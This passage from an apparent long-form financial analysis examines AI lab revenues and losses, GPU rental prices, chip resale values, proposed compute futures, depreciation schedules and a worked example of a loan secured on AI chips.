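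In October, OpenAI gave its annualised revenue as about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before. Landymore writes that people took the difference as an admission of weakness and a possible sign of a bubble. Axios later reported that the higher figure had counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. If the same ratio held for the whole third quarter, Anthropic's method would raise OpenAI's revenue from $10 billion to about $14 billion, closer to Anthropic's $17 billion, without changing OpenAI's loss.

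### Does the next model cause the loss?

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have suggested that each model covers its own development cost, and that a lab loses money only because it is already paying for a bigger successor. The arithmetic is sound. Suppose each model earns 1.63 times its cost, as in the example with the four-month half-life, and earns all of it in the year after its development. Suppose also that each new model costs twice as much as the last until the fourth year, when the lab stops increasing its spending.

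| Year | Gross profit from last year's model | Cost of developing the next one | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | $6 billion | −$6.0 billion |
| 2 | $9.8 billion | $12 billion | −$2.2 billion |
| 3 | $19.5 billion | $24 billion | −$4.5 billion |
| 4 | $39.1 billion | $24 billion | +$15.1 billion |

Every model in this example is a good investment, returning 1.63 times its development cost, but the lab loses money for three years because development costs keep doubling. It makes a loss whenever those costs grow by a larger factor than each model returns. A lender might reasonably accept such losses, because the lab could end them by keeping its spending constant.

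GPT-5 doesn't fit this account. It earned $2 billion of gross profit on $5 billion of research, or 0.4 times its cost, so OpenAI would have lost money even if the next model had cost no more. In 2025, the company had revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which relies on press reports of the audited statement. Without the $15 billion that Sevilla and colleagues estimate for research, it would still have lost almost $6 billion. Some of that remaining loss came from serving free users and from Microsoft's share of revenue, both of which would have continued if research had stopped.

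Anthropic's recent results support Amodei's argument much better. In the second quarter of 2026 it made an operating profit even after counting the cost of research on models it had yet to sell, so sales of existing models paid for their successors as well as their own running costs. It did this for only one quarter by the standard accounting measure and two by the adjusted one. Share-based pay is a real cost to shareholders, but it doesn't use cash needed for rent.

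Anthropic reached this position because its revenue grew faster than its spending. Third-quarter revenue was twelve times its level a year earlier, while computing spending has been growing about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The gap between the two growth rates is now much narrower. Growth of 47% a quarter, if it lasted a year, would multiply revenue by 4.6, only slightly more than the fourfold growth in computing spending. Any further slowdown in revenue growth would push Anthropic back into losses unless it also slowed its spending.

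### What happens to a lab that stops

The usual reply to Altman and Amodei is that a lab can't choose the fourth year of that table, because if it stops developing better models, its lead ends within months and the profit on its old ones starts to fall. Models that can run on a personal computer now match the frontier's performance within about a year. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) concludes that a company would struggle to keep a market advantage with a fixed level of capability. On this view, the next model is more a cost of keeping existing customers than an investment in growth, so spending on it should be counted as a running cost.

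Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a claim that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to speed up its own AI research. Anthropic added $5.4 billion of quarterly revenue in the third quarter, down from $6.8 billion in the second. Mowshowitz links the slower growth to a "rough patch" in which users disliked several of Anthropic's models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) raises another possible explanation, that demand for Anthropic's products is nearing saturation. Anthropic's growth slowed even though it kept releasing models, and a lab that stopped would presumably fare worse.

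The table and the reply can both be right, because they describe different situations. A lab that holds its spending level while its rivals double theirs will fall behind. If all the leading labs slowed down together, for example because investors had become cautious, each new model would stay near the front for longer and have more time to earn back its cost. Open-weight developers would still catch up, though they would have less to copy. A reader of *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how such a slowdown could instead end with labs running short of cash, investment in infrastructure collapsing and financial institutions panicking.

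Leases make stopping even less attractive. An ordinary software company saves most of a project's cost by cancelling it, but a lab that cancels a training run still owes rent on the chips. It saves money only if it can use them to serve paying customers or pass them to someone else. Of the $630 billion of infrastructure contracts that Tully examined, about 70% by value, or $441 billion, are non-cancellable. Rijo reports that Anthropic's total purchase and lease commitments had reached $895.4 billion by November, including some signed after the end of September.

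Anthropic must pay about $70 billion of this within twelve months. At its third-quarter rate, its revenue is $68 billion a year. Without further growth, the payments would use up all of that revenue, leaving nothing to pay its staff. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, so it could cover such a shortfall for a year or two. The later payments are far larger, and Williams calculates that Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup its spending.

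OpenAI needs money from investors much sooner. It has completed the first $11 billion of a new funding round that values the company at $1.25 trillion, and has postponed its stock-market listing until 2027. The $11 billion roughly equals its adjusted operating loss for one quarter, but may last somewhat more or less than three months because operating losses differ from cash spending.

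## What cheaper models do to the earnings and resale value of chips

If a lab can no longer pay rent on its chips, the lender's repayment depends on how much others would pay to rent or buy them. Both amounts depend on how much income the chips can still produce, which cheaper models can reduce or increase.

### What a chip earns in an hour

The income from a chip that serves a model is:

Earnings per hour = price per token × tokens served per hour × share of hours sold

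Suppose a chip produces 3.6 million tokens an hour, a million tokens sell for $1, and customers use the chip 80% of the time. It earns an average of $2.88 an hour. If the price of tokens from an equally capable model falls to $0.20 per million over the next year while better software triples the chip's output, the chip earns $1.73 an hour, or 40% less. If the price falls only to a third of its original level, the chip still earns $2.88.

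An existing chip can run better algorithms but doesn't benefit from better hardware. Gundlach and colleagues' figures for GPQA imply that such a chip would earn about 40% less from the same capability, and their figures for AIME imply 72% less.

These earnings go to whoever sells the tokens, often a lab or host that rents the chip. If the rent is $2 an hour, the seller starts with a margin of 88 cents an hour, and a price war uses up that margin first. If earnings fall to $1.73 an hour, the seller loses money on this model and has to find a better use for the chip or rent a cheaper one.

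Better hardware is the biggest threat to the owner of an existing chip. Better software lowers the price of tokens but also increases the chip's output, and thinner margins reduce the seller's profit. New hardware lowers the price without increasing an existing chip's output. If new chips were plentiful, the 30% annual fall in computing costs that Gundlach and colleagues assume would by itself reduce an existing chip's rent by about 30% a year.

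### Newer models and newer chips

An owner can switch a chip to a newer, more capable model. In the example, the old model brings in $1.73 an hour after a year, but a newer model that sells for $1 per million tokens and runs at the original speed would bring in $2.88 again. New models have tended to launch at prices close to those of the models they surpass, so owners have been able to restore their revenue this way.

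But older chips may run newer models badly if those models are larger or need more memory. Tunguz compared the rents of two Nvidia chips, the Hopper-generation H200 and the newer, Blackwell-generation B200. The gap shrank sharply in late 2025 but widened after OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, reaching $1.80 an hour by April. Tunguz reads this as a sign of depreciation. But if both rents rise, the gap can widen without the older chip earning less.

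SemiAnalysis reports that Blackwell chips running leading models produce 30 times as many tokens per second as Hopper chips did a year earlier. Some of that gain comes from a year of software improvements, which may help Hopper chips too. In late November 2026, a Blackwell B200 rented for $9.52 an hour and an H100, the original Hopper chip, for $2.95, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Customers with a choice wouldn't pay a third of the B200's rent for a thirtieth of its output, so either the difference is much smaller in the work that H100s do, or customers can't get enough Blackwell chips.

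Newer chips also do more work per watt. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains why this can lead the owner of a data centre with no spare power to replace old chips that are still profitable. Suppose an old chip earns $2 an hour and uses one kilowatt, while a new one earns $8 an hour and uses two. Replacing two old chips with one new one earns an extra $4 an hour, or about $25,000 a year if customers use the chip 70% of the time. The owner should switch if the extra earnings over the new chip's life exceed the cost of the new chip.

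The electricity bill itself matters much less. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, estimates that running an A100, Nvidia's chip from 2020, costs about 40 cents an hour in cash, of which only 5 cents is for power and the rest is for data centre space. Old chips are therefore at risk mainly where a site's power connection is full and new chips are available to replace them.

Older data centers give the earnings and resale value of old chips some protection, because an owner may have to rebuild much of the site before installing new racks. A rack of ordinary servers used to draw 5 to 10 kilowatts and needed only air cooling, whereas a rack of the newest AI chips draws 80 to 120 kilowatts or more and often needs liquid cooling, according to Van Nieuwerburgh. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* lists power constraints and legacy infrastructure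 among the reasons old chips are still profitable.

### When cheaper AI raises demand for chips

Open-weight models run on the same chips as closed ones. A customer who leaves Anthropic for a company that hosts Kimi K3 still needs chip time, so the switch can hurt Anthropic without hurting chip owners as a group. Lower prices may also lead customers to use more tokens. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, and optimists about AI expect efficiency gains to increase the use of computing in the same way.

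Whether they are right depends partly on why the price fell. The chip time that the market needs is:

Chip-hours = tokens sold ÷ tokens produced per chip-hour

If labs halve their prices by accepting smaller margins, each chip still produces the same number of tokens, so every extra token sold needs extra chip time. If prices halve because software doubles each chip's output, labs have to sell twice as many tokens to keep the same chips busy. The table applies two of the elasticities estimated from OpenRouter's data.

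| Why the price halves | Chip-hours if the elasticity is 0.78 | Chip-hours if the elasticity is 1.11 |
|---|---|---|
| Labs accept smaller margins | 72% more | 116% more |
| Software doubles each chip's output | 14% fewer | 8% more |

These figures probably overstate the elasticity for the whole market, which is probably below one. In the short run, then, a price war among labs should increase demand for the chips used to serve models, and more efficient software should reduce it.

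A price war could still reduce demand for chips by shrinking labs' research budgets. OpenAI, which pays for research partly from its margins, spent about as much on computing for research in 2025 as on serving users. If research takes half of all chip time and labs cut that time in half, serving has to grow by 50% to make up for the lost demand.

The short-run response of demand to price leaves out uses that don't exist yet, and new uses seem to account for most of the growth. If the 13.6% price drop on Vercel's AI Gateway in July 2026 had caused all of that month's growth in volume, the elasticity would be about 3.2, roughly three times the highest estimate.

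If software triples each chip's output every year, token sales must also triple, or grow 9.6% a month, to keep the existing chips busy. If the number of chips also doubles, sales must grow sixfold. AI Gateway has been growing much faster than that, but it is one service and may be taking business from others. Growth from new uses can also slow for reasons unrelated to price, such as a run of disappointing models.

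### What H100s have rented for

The H100 has the longest useful price record of the chips behind today's loans. Most of the figures below come from Zeoli. Those for one-year contracts originally come from SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. 정's *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026) reports the 7 September rate from Ornn, a platform for trading computing time. The October figures come from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

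| Date | H100 rent per hour | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | Over $8 | Market rent during the first shortage |
| Mid-2024 | $4.77 | Spot rents |
| Early 2025 | $3.60 | Spot rents |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contracts |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contracts |
| 7 September 2026 | $3.28 | Ornn's cloud rate |
| 14 September 2026 | $2.75 | Spot index |
| Mid-October 2026 | $2.74 | Neocloud transactions |
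| Mid-October 2026 | $3.53 | Advertised rates |
| 28 November 2026 | $2.95 | Implied rent |

Data Gravity, Zeoli's newsletter, has also dated the $8 rent to early 2024. The drop from $8 to $1.70 overstates the decline because it compares a spot rent with a one-year rent, which is normally lower in exchange for the commitment. But the spot rent alone fell by more than half in about 18 months.

The recovery began in late 2025. By early 2026, no chips of any type were available for immediate rental, and customers were keeping the ones they had even after prices rose. By July, Nishball and colleagues knew of only a few neoclouds that still offered one-year contracts, and some wanted up to the full value of the contract in advance. 정 reports that companies were turning to H100s because they couldn't get enough of Nvidia's newer chips.

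This recovery is the best evidence that chip rents need not fall when models get cheaper. One-year H100 rents rose 38% in the five months to March 2026. At the usual rates of decline, the price of a given AI capability would have fallen by a factor of two or three in that time. Rents seem to depend on the supply of chips relative to total demand for computing, and a shortage of chips outweighed the effect of cheaper tokens.

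The same shortage may be keeping up rents for older chips that are becoming obsolete. An H100 rented for 49% as much as a B200 on 7 September, but only 31% as much on 28 November. The two figures may come from different indices, and rents are volatile (the H200's rose almost 15% in one week). Still, if Blackwell chips became plentiful and the B200's rent fell to $5, an H100 at 31% of that would rent for about $1.55, less than it earned at the bottom of the market in 2025.

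The pricing of long contracts suggests that owners and customers expect rents to fall. Nishball and colleagues model the rent of a GB300, a Blackwell chip, at $6.75 an hour on a one-year contract and about $4.00 on a fixed six-year one. Six successive one-year contracts would average $4.00 only if the rent fell by about 22% a year. In their example of a backstop from Nvidia, the guaranteed rent starts at $3.68 and averages $2.36 over six years. At a constant rate of decline, that is a fall of about 18% a year.

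The A100's rent has fallen at a similar pace. Amazon charged $4.10 an hour for one in 2020, and A100s now rent for $1.02 to $1.58. Zeoli calculates this as a fall of 18% a year. The calculation compares Amazon's list price with a market rate, so the true fall was probably slower. At 18% a year, a chip earns 55% of its original rent after three years and 30% after six. But rents can fall much faster for a year or two, as the H100's did, which is long enough to cause trouble for a borrower that needs a new customer.

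### What a used chip would sell for

A buyer who plans to keep a chip running should pay no more than its future income is worth today:

Value = sum over the remaining years of (rent − running cost) × hours rented ÷ (1 + required return)ᵗ

Suppose a three-year-old H100 can work for three more years. Zeoli puts its original cost at $40,000, including a share of the server and network. He assumes that customers rent the chip for 6,132 hours a year and that it costs 40 cents an hour to run. If the rent starts at $2.35 an hour and falls 18% a year, a buyer who wants a 12% return could pay about $23,300 for the chip. If the rent starts at $1.70 and falls at the same rate, the buyer could pay about $15,200. The chip's value falls by 35%, more than the 28% drop in rent, because the running cost stays the same.

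The seller gets that much only if the buyer takes over a working cluster. A buyer who moves the equipment must disconnect it, test it and install it in a building with suitable power and cooling. Data Gravity estimates that two- to three-year-old hardware is worth 50% to 70% of its original price if it stays in place, and 30% to 50% in a distressed sale, before the cost of installing it elsewhere.

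*Collateralized Chip Obligations (CCOs)*, by Les Barclays, uses lower figures from AltStreet, which publishes reference values for chips used as collateral. AltStreet values a $40,000 H100 at $12,000 after three years. It expects an orderly sale to take 90 days and recover 70% to 80% of market value. In a market with many distressed sellers, it expects a sale to take 180 days and recover 50% to 60%, with fees taking another 10% to 15%.

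| Three-year-old H100 that cost $40,000 | Value | Share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Running cluster, Data Gravity | $20,000 to $28,000 | 50% to 70% |
| Future income, rent starting at $2.35 | $23,300 | 58% |
| Future income, rent starting at $1.70 | $15,200 | 38% |
| Market value, AltStreet | $12,000 | 30% |
| Distressed sale, Data Gravity | $12,000 to $20,000 | 30% to 50% |
| Distressed sale, AltStreet's rates, after fees | About $5,600 | 14% |

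The two distressed values differ by a factor of two to four, and there are too few recorded sales to tell which is more accurate. The broadest public record covers three years and lists 10,911 used units sold for $26.3 million. They averaged about $2,400 each, so most must have been much older or cheaper than an H100. The record doesn't include private sales.

The H100's resale price has depended more on scarcity than on age. Used H100s sold for as much as $50,000 in mid-2024, according to Hashrate Index, and their price then dropped sharply as supply increased. Les Barclays puts the price of a new one at $35,000 to $40,000. A lender who valued the collateral at its 2024 resale price would have greatly overestimated what it would later sell for, and borrowers are most likely to default when chips are plentiful and sell for less.

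Data Gravity considers it significant that Nvidia won't guarantee the resale price of its chips. In August 2026 Nvidia promised up to $105 billion to protect the value of data centres that SB Energy is building for OpenAI, but this covers the buildings and power equipment, not Nvidia's own hardware. However, Nvidia guarantees some neoclouds a minimum rent for six years, so it is evidently willing to take some of the risk that a chip will earn less, as long as the chip stays installed and working.

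### Futures on chip rents

A futures contract would let chip owners fix part of their income in advance. CME Group, a large American derivatives exchange, planned to list futures on H100 and B200 rents on 5 October 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October*). The contracts would settle in cash against daily indices from Silicon Data, a company that collects rental prices.

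Suppose an owner sells futures at $2.50 an hour. If the index falls to $1.80, the futures pay 70 cents for each hour they cover, which makes up for the lower rent. If it rises to $3.20, the owner pays 70 cents out of the higher rent and keeps $2.50. A lender could treat that income as much safer than income from renting at market rates.

The launch didn't happen on time. The exchange still lacked approval from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator (Campbell, *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*). CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, had complained in August about the long review, since the prediction market Kalshi already offered a similar product (Bautzer, 2026, *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*). In late October he still hoped for approval "sooner rather than later" (Basar, 2026, *CME on Track for Record Year*). By then the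 CFTC had received more than 100 responses to its questions about such contracts (Srinivasan, 2026, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*).

The CFTC has asked whether computing is standardised enough to support futures. The two measures of H100 rents in mid-October were 29% apart, so an owner whose rent didn't follow the index could lose money on both the chip and the hedge.

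Chip time is also harder to price in advance than oil. A trader can buy oil today, store it and deliver it later, which keeps the futures price close to today's price plus the cost of storage and interest. 杨 points out in *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货，追踪H100与B200租赁成本* that nobody can store an unused chip-hour. The price of a chip-time future therefore depends much more on forecasts.

Silicon Data's forward prices extend only 36 months, while CoreWeave's latest loans last more than five years. Futures would also protect only the rent, not the resale price. After a default, the lender owns a particular rack in a particular building, and Data Gravity notes that futures would not hedge its condition, location or moving costs.

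### The dispute over useful life

Companies spread the cost of a chip over the years they expect to use it, deducting part of it from profit each year as depreciation. For a $40,000 chip, depreciation is $6,667 a year over six years, $10,000 over four and $13,333 over three. The choice of period changes reported profit but not the cash the chip brings in. CoreWeave uses six years and Nebius uses four, even for identical hardware.

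The six-year schedule predates most of the spending on AI chips. Amazon's cloud business was the first to extend the assumed life of its equipment, and by 2023 the three largest cloud companies had all settled on six years, according to SiliconANGLE. They based this on their experience with ordinary servers, which they could move to less demanding work as the machines aged.

Michael Burry, an investor who bet against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, thinks six years is far too long for AI chips. He puts their economic life at two to three years, and Nvidia releases a new generation every 12 to 18 months. Duprey (2026), in *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast*, reports his estimate that big technology companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Jim Chanos, who also bets on falling share prices, argues for a similar life.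 Tully (2026) describes a report in which Chris Brightman of the investment firm Research Affiliates also argues that the hardware quickly becomes obsolete.

Chip owners reply that much older chips are still in heavy use. In August 2026 CoreWeave announced a new contract for A100s that runs until 2029, nine years after the model's release (박, 2026, *‘2~3년이면 끝’이라던 GPU…6년 된 엔비디아 A100, 2029년까지 돈 번다*). The chips may be newer than the model, since Nvidia sold A100s for several years. Alphabet's head of infrastructure has said its seven- and eight-year-old TPUs are fully used. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors in August that its chips were "fully utilized across every cloud we serve". These companies all gain if investors believe chips last, but the rents on old chips support their claims.

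The chips also rarely break. Zeoli traces a widely quoted failure rate of 9% a year to a Meta paper that counted interruptions to a training run, most of which a restart could fix. At one American research centre, staff replaced 0.36% of A100s and 0.82% of H100s a year. The H100 figure is a rough estimate based on only two chips over five months. Google's cloud business kept Nvidia's P100 in service for nine years after its launch.

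A chip can work for six years or more, but a lender can't tell from that how quickly it loses value. Zeoli argues that accountants should keep the six-year life and charge more of the cost in the early years. Under the sum-of-years-digits method, the numbers from one to six add up to 21, so a company charges 6/21 of the cost in the first year, 5/21 in the second, and so on. The table compares the value left in a company's accounts under each method with AltStreet's market values.

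| Age | Six years, equal charges | Four years, equal charges | Three years, equal charges | Six years, sum of digits | AltStreet's market value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| 1 year | $33,300 | $30,000 | $26,700 | $28,600 | $28,000 |
| 2 years | $26,700 | $20,000 | $13,300 | $19,000 | $18,000 |
| 3 years | $20,000 | $10,000 | $0 | $11,400 | $12,000 |

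The sum-of-digits schedule stays within about $1,000 of AltStreet's values throughout. If those values are right, a six-year life is reasonable, but the usual equal charges overstate a three-year-old chip's value by $8,000. Burry would then be right that current profits look too high, even though he underestimates how long chips remain useful. Zeoli calculates that the equal charges add about ten percentage points to owners' margins while their fleets grow 50% to 75% a year, a benefit that would disappear if growth stopped.

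How quickly a chip pays for itself depends heavily on when its owner bought it. Zeoli estimates that an H100 bought in late 2023 and rented out at spot prices earned $32,500 after running costs in its first year and $17,800 in its second, so it recovered its $40,000 cost in about 17 months. At a constant rent of $1.70 an hour, the same chip would have needed five years, excluding loan interest.

In March 2025 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, joked that once Blackwell chips were shipping in volume "you couldn't give Hoppers away". He has been wrong so far because chips are in short supply. Duprey points out that the shortage could ease as Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, arrives. Kress expects supply to stay tight at least until Nvidia's 2028 financial year ends, in January 2028. The first big chip contracts, from 2023 and 2024, start to expire in 2027, when owners may still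 find it easy to replace a customer. But many of the chips behind CoreWeave's August 2026 loan will need new customers in 2029, more than a year after the period Kress's forecast covers.

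## A worked loan under slow and fast falls in rental rates

A borrower can withstand a larger fall in chip rents without missing a payment if it has more spare income, has a longer customer contract and keeps some of its surplus. The figures for the loan below are invented, but its terms resemble those of real loans.

The borrower buys $100 of hardware with $20 of its own money and an $80 loan, which it repays in five equal yearly payments at 8% interest:

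Yearly payment = loan × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ᴺ) = 80 × 0.08 ÷ (1 − 1.08⁻⁵) = $20.04

Here r is the interest rate and N is the number of years. The chips earn $36 of rent in the first year and cost $6 to run, which leaves $30 for debt payments and gives a debt cover ratio of about 1.5. That is fairly comfortable, since Nishball and colleagues report that banks want at least 1.3 when they lend against Nvidia's guarantee of a minimum rent.

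The borrower needs $26.04 of rent a year to cover the payment and the running costs, so it can still cover both if rent falls about 28% from its starting level. At the starting rent of $36, it has a surplus of $9.96 a year, which it can pay out to its owner or keep.

### How fast rents can fall

Suppose market rents fall by the same share, d, every year. If the borrower has no contract and accepts the market rate each year, its rent is lowest in year five, after four falls:

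36 × (1 − d)⁴ ≥ 26.04, so d can be at most 7.8%

Now suppose a customer pays $36 a year for three years, and a second customer then takes the chips for two years at the market rate. Rents have fallen three times by then:

36 × (1 − d)³ ≥ 26.04, so d can be at most 10.2%

The contract raises the limit only slightly, because the borrower still has to manage on the market rate in the last two years. If it keeps the surplus from the contracted years, however, it starts year four with $29.89 (ignoring interest) and can spend half of that in each remaining year:

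36 × (1 − d)³ + 29.89 ÷ 2 ≥ 26.04, so d can be at most about 32%

The table shows the largest yearly fall in rents at which the borrower can make every payment.

| | Surplus paid out | Surplus kept |
|---|---|---|
| No contract | 7.8% | 16% |
| Three-year contract, then two years at the market rate | 10.2% | 32% |

The next table shows the loan with rental rates falling at three speeds. It gives the cash left after running costs, in dollars, and the debt column assumes that the borrower makes every payment. In any year when the cash is below $20.04, it doesn't cover that year's payment.

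| Year | Debt at year-end | No contract, 9% fall | No contract, 18% fall | No contract, 40% fall | Contract, 9% fall | Contract, 18% fall | Contract, 40% fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.4 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| 2 | 51.6 | 26.8 | 23.5 | 15.6 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| 3 | 35.7 | 23.8 | 18.2 | 7.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| 4 | 18.6 | 21.1 | 13.8 | 1.8 | 21.1 | 13.8 | 1.8 |
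| 5 | 0 | 18.7 | 10.3 | −1.3 | 21.1 | 13.8 | 1.8 |

Without a contract, the first shortfall comes in year five, three or two, depending on how fast rents fall. With the contract, it comes in year four at both of the faster rates, when the borrower owes $35.7. If rents fell 18% a year, a borrower that had kept its surplus could then cover the whole shortfall and have $17.5 left over, but if they fell 40% a year, it would run out of money in year five, $6.6 short.

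### Comparison with real rents

The two faster rates resemble actual falls in chip rents. The A100's rent has fallen about 18% a year since 2020, and the prices of long contracts imply future falls of 18% to 22%. The H100's spot rent fell roughly 40% a year between the summer of 2023 and early 2025. All these rates are well above 10.2%, so the borrower in the example would miss a payment in year four unless it had kept a reserve or its owner put in more money.

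In real contracts, a customer who expects rents to fall will want a three-year price below today's market rate, which makes the drop at the end of the contract a little smaller. If both contracts charged the average rent expected over their term, an 18% yearly decline would cut the borrower's rent by 40% at re-letting, instead of 45%. Both cuts exceed the 28% the borrower can afford without a reserve.

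Rents also move unevenly, so it matters when a contract ends. An owner who signed a one-year H100 contract in October 2025 got 28% less than one who signed five months later. That difference is as large as the biggest fall in rent that the borrower in the example can afford.

### Why token prices don't belong in the formula

The formula uses the rent for a chip, which need not fall as fast as the price of tokens. On several of the better estimates, the price of a given AI capability falls at least fivefold a year, or at least 80%. But much of the fall in token prices comes from better software, which also lets each chip produce more tokens. If rents did fall by 80% a year, the chips in the example would earn 29 cents in year four, and no plausible reserve would prevent a default.

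A fall of about that size, for example, cuts an existing chip's earnings by only about 40% on Gundlach and colleagues' GPQA figures. When chips are scarce, rental rates can rise even while tokens get cheaper, as H100 rates did in the winter of 2025–26.

If chips were plentiful, a better guess is that rents would fall 30% a year, the assumed rate of decline in the cost of computing. The borrower in the example could then barely repay the loan with a three-year contract and a full reserve, and would have $2.5 left over.

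Cheaper tokens can still hurt the lender during the contract if a price war leaves the customer unable to pay.

### If the customer defaults in year two

Suppose the customer pays for one year and then fails. The borrower owes $66.4 and has $9.96 in reserve if it kept its first surplus. The borrower takes six months to find a new customer, while the running costs continue.

Even if the new customer pays the original rate, the chips earn only $18 in year two. After running costs, that leaves $12 towards a payment of $20.04. The reserve covers the gap, with less than $2 remaining. If the new rate is more than about 11% below the original, the borrower misses the payment. Without the reserve, the borrower would miss it even at the original rate.

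Rents would probably have fallen, because a large lab that fails gives up many chips at once.

### Which terms matter most

The next table shows the effect of changing one term of the loan at a time. In each case, a new customer rents the chips at the market rate for the rest of the loan.

| Change | Largest yearly fall, surplus paid out | Largest yearly fall, surplus kept | Debt when the first contract ends |
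|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 32% | $35.7 |
| Interest rate of 6% | 11.5% | 38% | $34.8 |
| Interest rate of 10% | 9.0% | 27% | $36.6 |
| Four-year loan | 5.7% | 29% | $22.4 |
| Six-year loan | 13.5% | 33% | $44.6 |
| Two-year contract | 15.0% | 27% | $51.6 |
| Four-year contract | 7.8% | No limit | $18.6 |
| Chips idle for three months after the contract | 1.2% | 29% | $35.7 |
| Chips idle for six months after the contract | Missed at any rent | 26% | $35.7 |
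| Rent of $32.05, for a cover ratio of 1.3 | 6.7% | 19% | $35.7 |

If the borrower pays out its surplus, idle time matters most. It can get through about 3.3 months without a customer if rents haven't fallen, but hardly any if they have. The length of the contract matters most if the borrower keeps its surplus, because after four contracted years it would have $39.85, enough to cover the last year's payment and running costs even if the chips earned nothing.

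Shortening the contract to two years appears to help a borrower that pays out its surplus, because the second customer signs before rents have fallen as far and then pays that rate for three years. But if rents fall too fast, the borrower gets into trouble a year earlier and owes $51.6 instead of $35.7. If the second customer signed for only a year at a time, the limit would be 7.8% whether the first contract lasted two years or three.

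Changing the length of the loan has little effect on a borrower with a full reserve. A longer loan reduces each payment but leaves more debt when the contract ends. If the lender required full repayment within the three-year contract to avoid depending on re-letting, the payments would be $31.04 a year, more than the $30 a year the chips earn after running costs. With a cover ratio of 1.3, three years of contracted income would support a loan of about $59.

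The size of the loan also has a large effect on these limits. CoreWeave's *Credit Agreement* (2026) for its $3.1 billion loan in May caps borrowing at 71.42% of the cost of the equipment, plus fees. At that level the borrower in the example would owe $17.89 a year, and the limits would rise to 12.8% without a reserve and 46% with one.

### What the lender could recover by selling the chips

At the end of the three-year contract, the borrower still owes $35.7. Data Gravity estimates that the chips would sell for $50 to $70 as a running cluster, which would repay the lender in full, or for $30 to $50 in a distressed sale, before any moving costs. In a distressed sale, the lender could recover everything at the top of that range but would lose $5.7 plus any moving costs at the bottom.

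AltStreet's lower reference values give the lender much less protection. The table applies the recovery rates and selling costs that Les Barclays uses with those values. An orderly sale brings 75% of market value, less 10% in selling costs, and a distressed sale brings 55%, less 15%.

| End of year | Debt | Market value | Orderly sale, after costs | Distressed sale, after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
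| 1 | $66.4 | $70 | $47 | $33 |
| 2 | $51.6 | $45 | $30 | $21 |
| 3 | $35.7 | $30 | $20 | $14 |

The lender would lose most after an early default. If it sold the chips at the end of year one, it would be $19 to $34 short, compared with $15 to $22 at the end of year three.

Les Barclays works through a similar example and finds that even a distressed sale would repay the lender, mainly because the loan is much smaller. The lender advances $12 million against 1,000 chips that cost $40 million, or $30 per $100 of hardware. After two years, for each $100 of original cost, the borrower owes $15 and a distressed sale brings in $21. Large deals typically lend 70% to 80% of the hardware's cost. At 80%, the lender would be owed $51.60 after two years and recover the same $21.

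These sale values also assume a particular path for rents. Suppose a buyer of the three-year-old chips expects to run them for three more years and wants a 12% return. The buyer could pay about $45 if rents keep falling 9% a year, $26 if they fall 18% a year, and less than $2 if they fall 40% a year. A sale of the running cluster would repay the $35.7 owed only if rents were falling by less than about 13% a year. A borrower that pays out its surplus misses payments if rents fall by more than 10.2% a year, so the collateral would fully protect the lender from such a default only if the annual fall were between 10.2% and about 13%.

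### Whether real borrowers keep their surplus

CoreWeave's May agreement requires the borrower to hold a reserve of only three months of interest and one month of principal. In the example, that would be about $2.1 at the start of year four, compared with $29.89 if the borrower had kept its whole surplus. The smaller reserve raises the limit from 10.2% a year to only 11.5%. The larger reserve on CoreWeave's March loan, about three months of all costs, would raise it to about 14%.

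Under the May agreement, CoreWeave can take each month's surplus if the borrower has made its scheduled payments, filled the reserve and isn't in default. These conditions don't depend on market rents, so a borrower with a good contract can pay out its surplus while the rent it will get from its next customer is falling.

A cash trap is a clause that stops these payouts and holds the surplus for the lenders. The trap in the May agreement takes effect if a serious breach of either customer contract gives one of the parties the right to end that contract. The March loan has a similar trigger and another for CoreWeave's bankruptcy, according to *Sell-Side Has CRWV Wrong*, an investor's argument for betting against CoreWeave. Falling rents don't activate either trap.

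The trap works best when there is a breach but the customer is still paying, for example after CoreWeave delivers machines late. In the worked loan, it would then save $9.96 a year. If the customer has stopped paying, there may be no surplus to trap.

Lenders also get a warning from the minimum cover ratio, which is 1.35 for the May and August loans. In the example, the ratio would fall below 1.35 if rent fell by just over 8%. With a three-year contract, rents falling 2.8% a year would be enough, a much smaller decline than it would take to cause a missed payment. The May agreement tests the ratio every month over the previous three months, so even a short gap between customers would lower it. If the chips in the example stood idle for one month, that quarter's ratio would drop to about 0.9.

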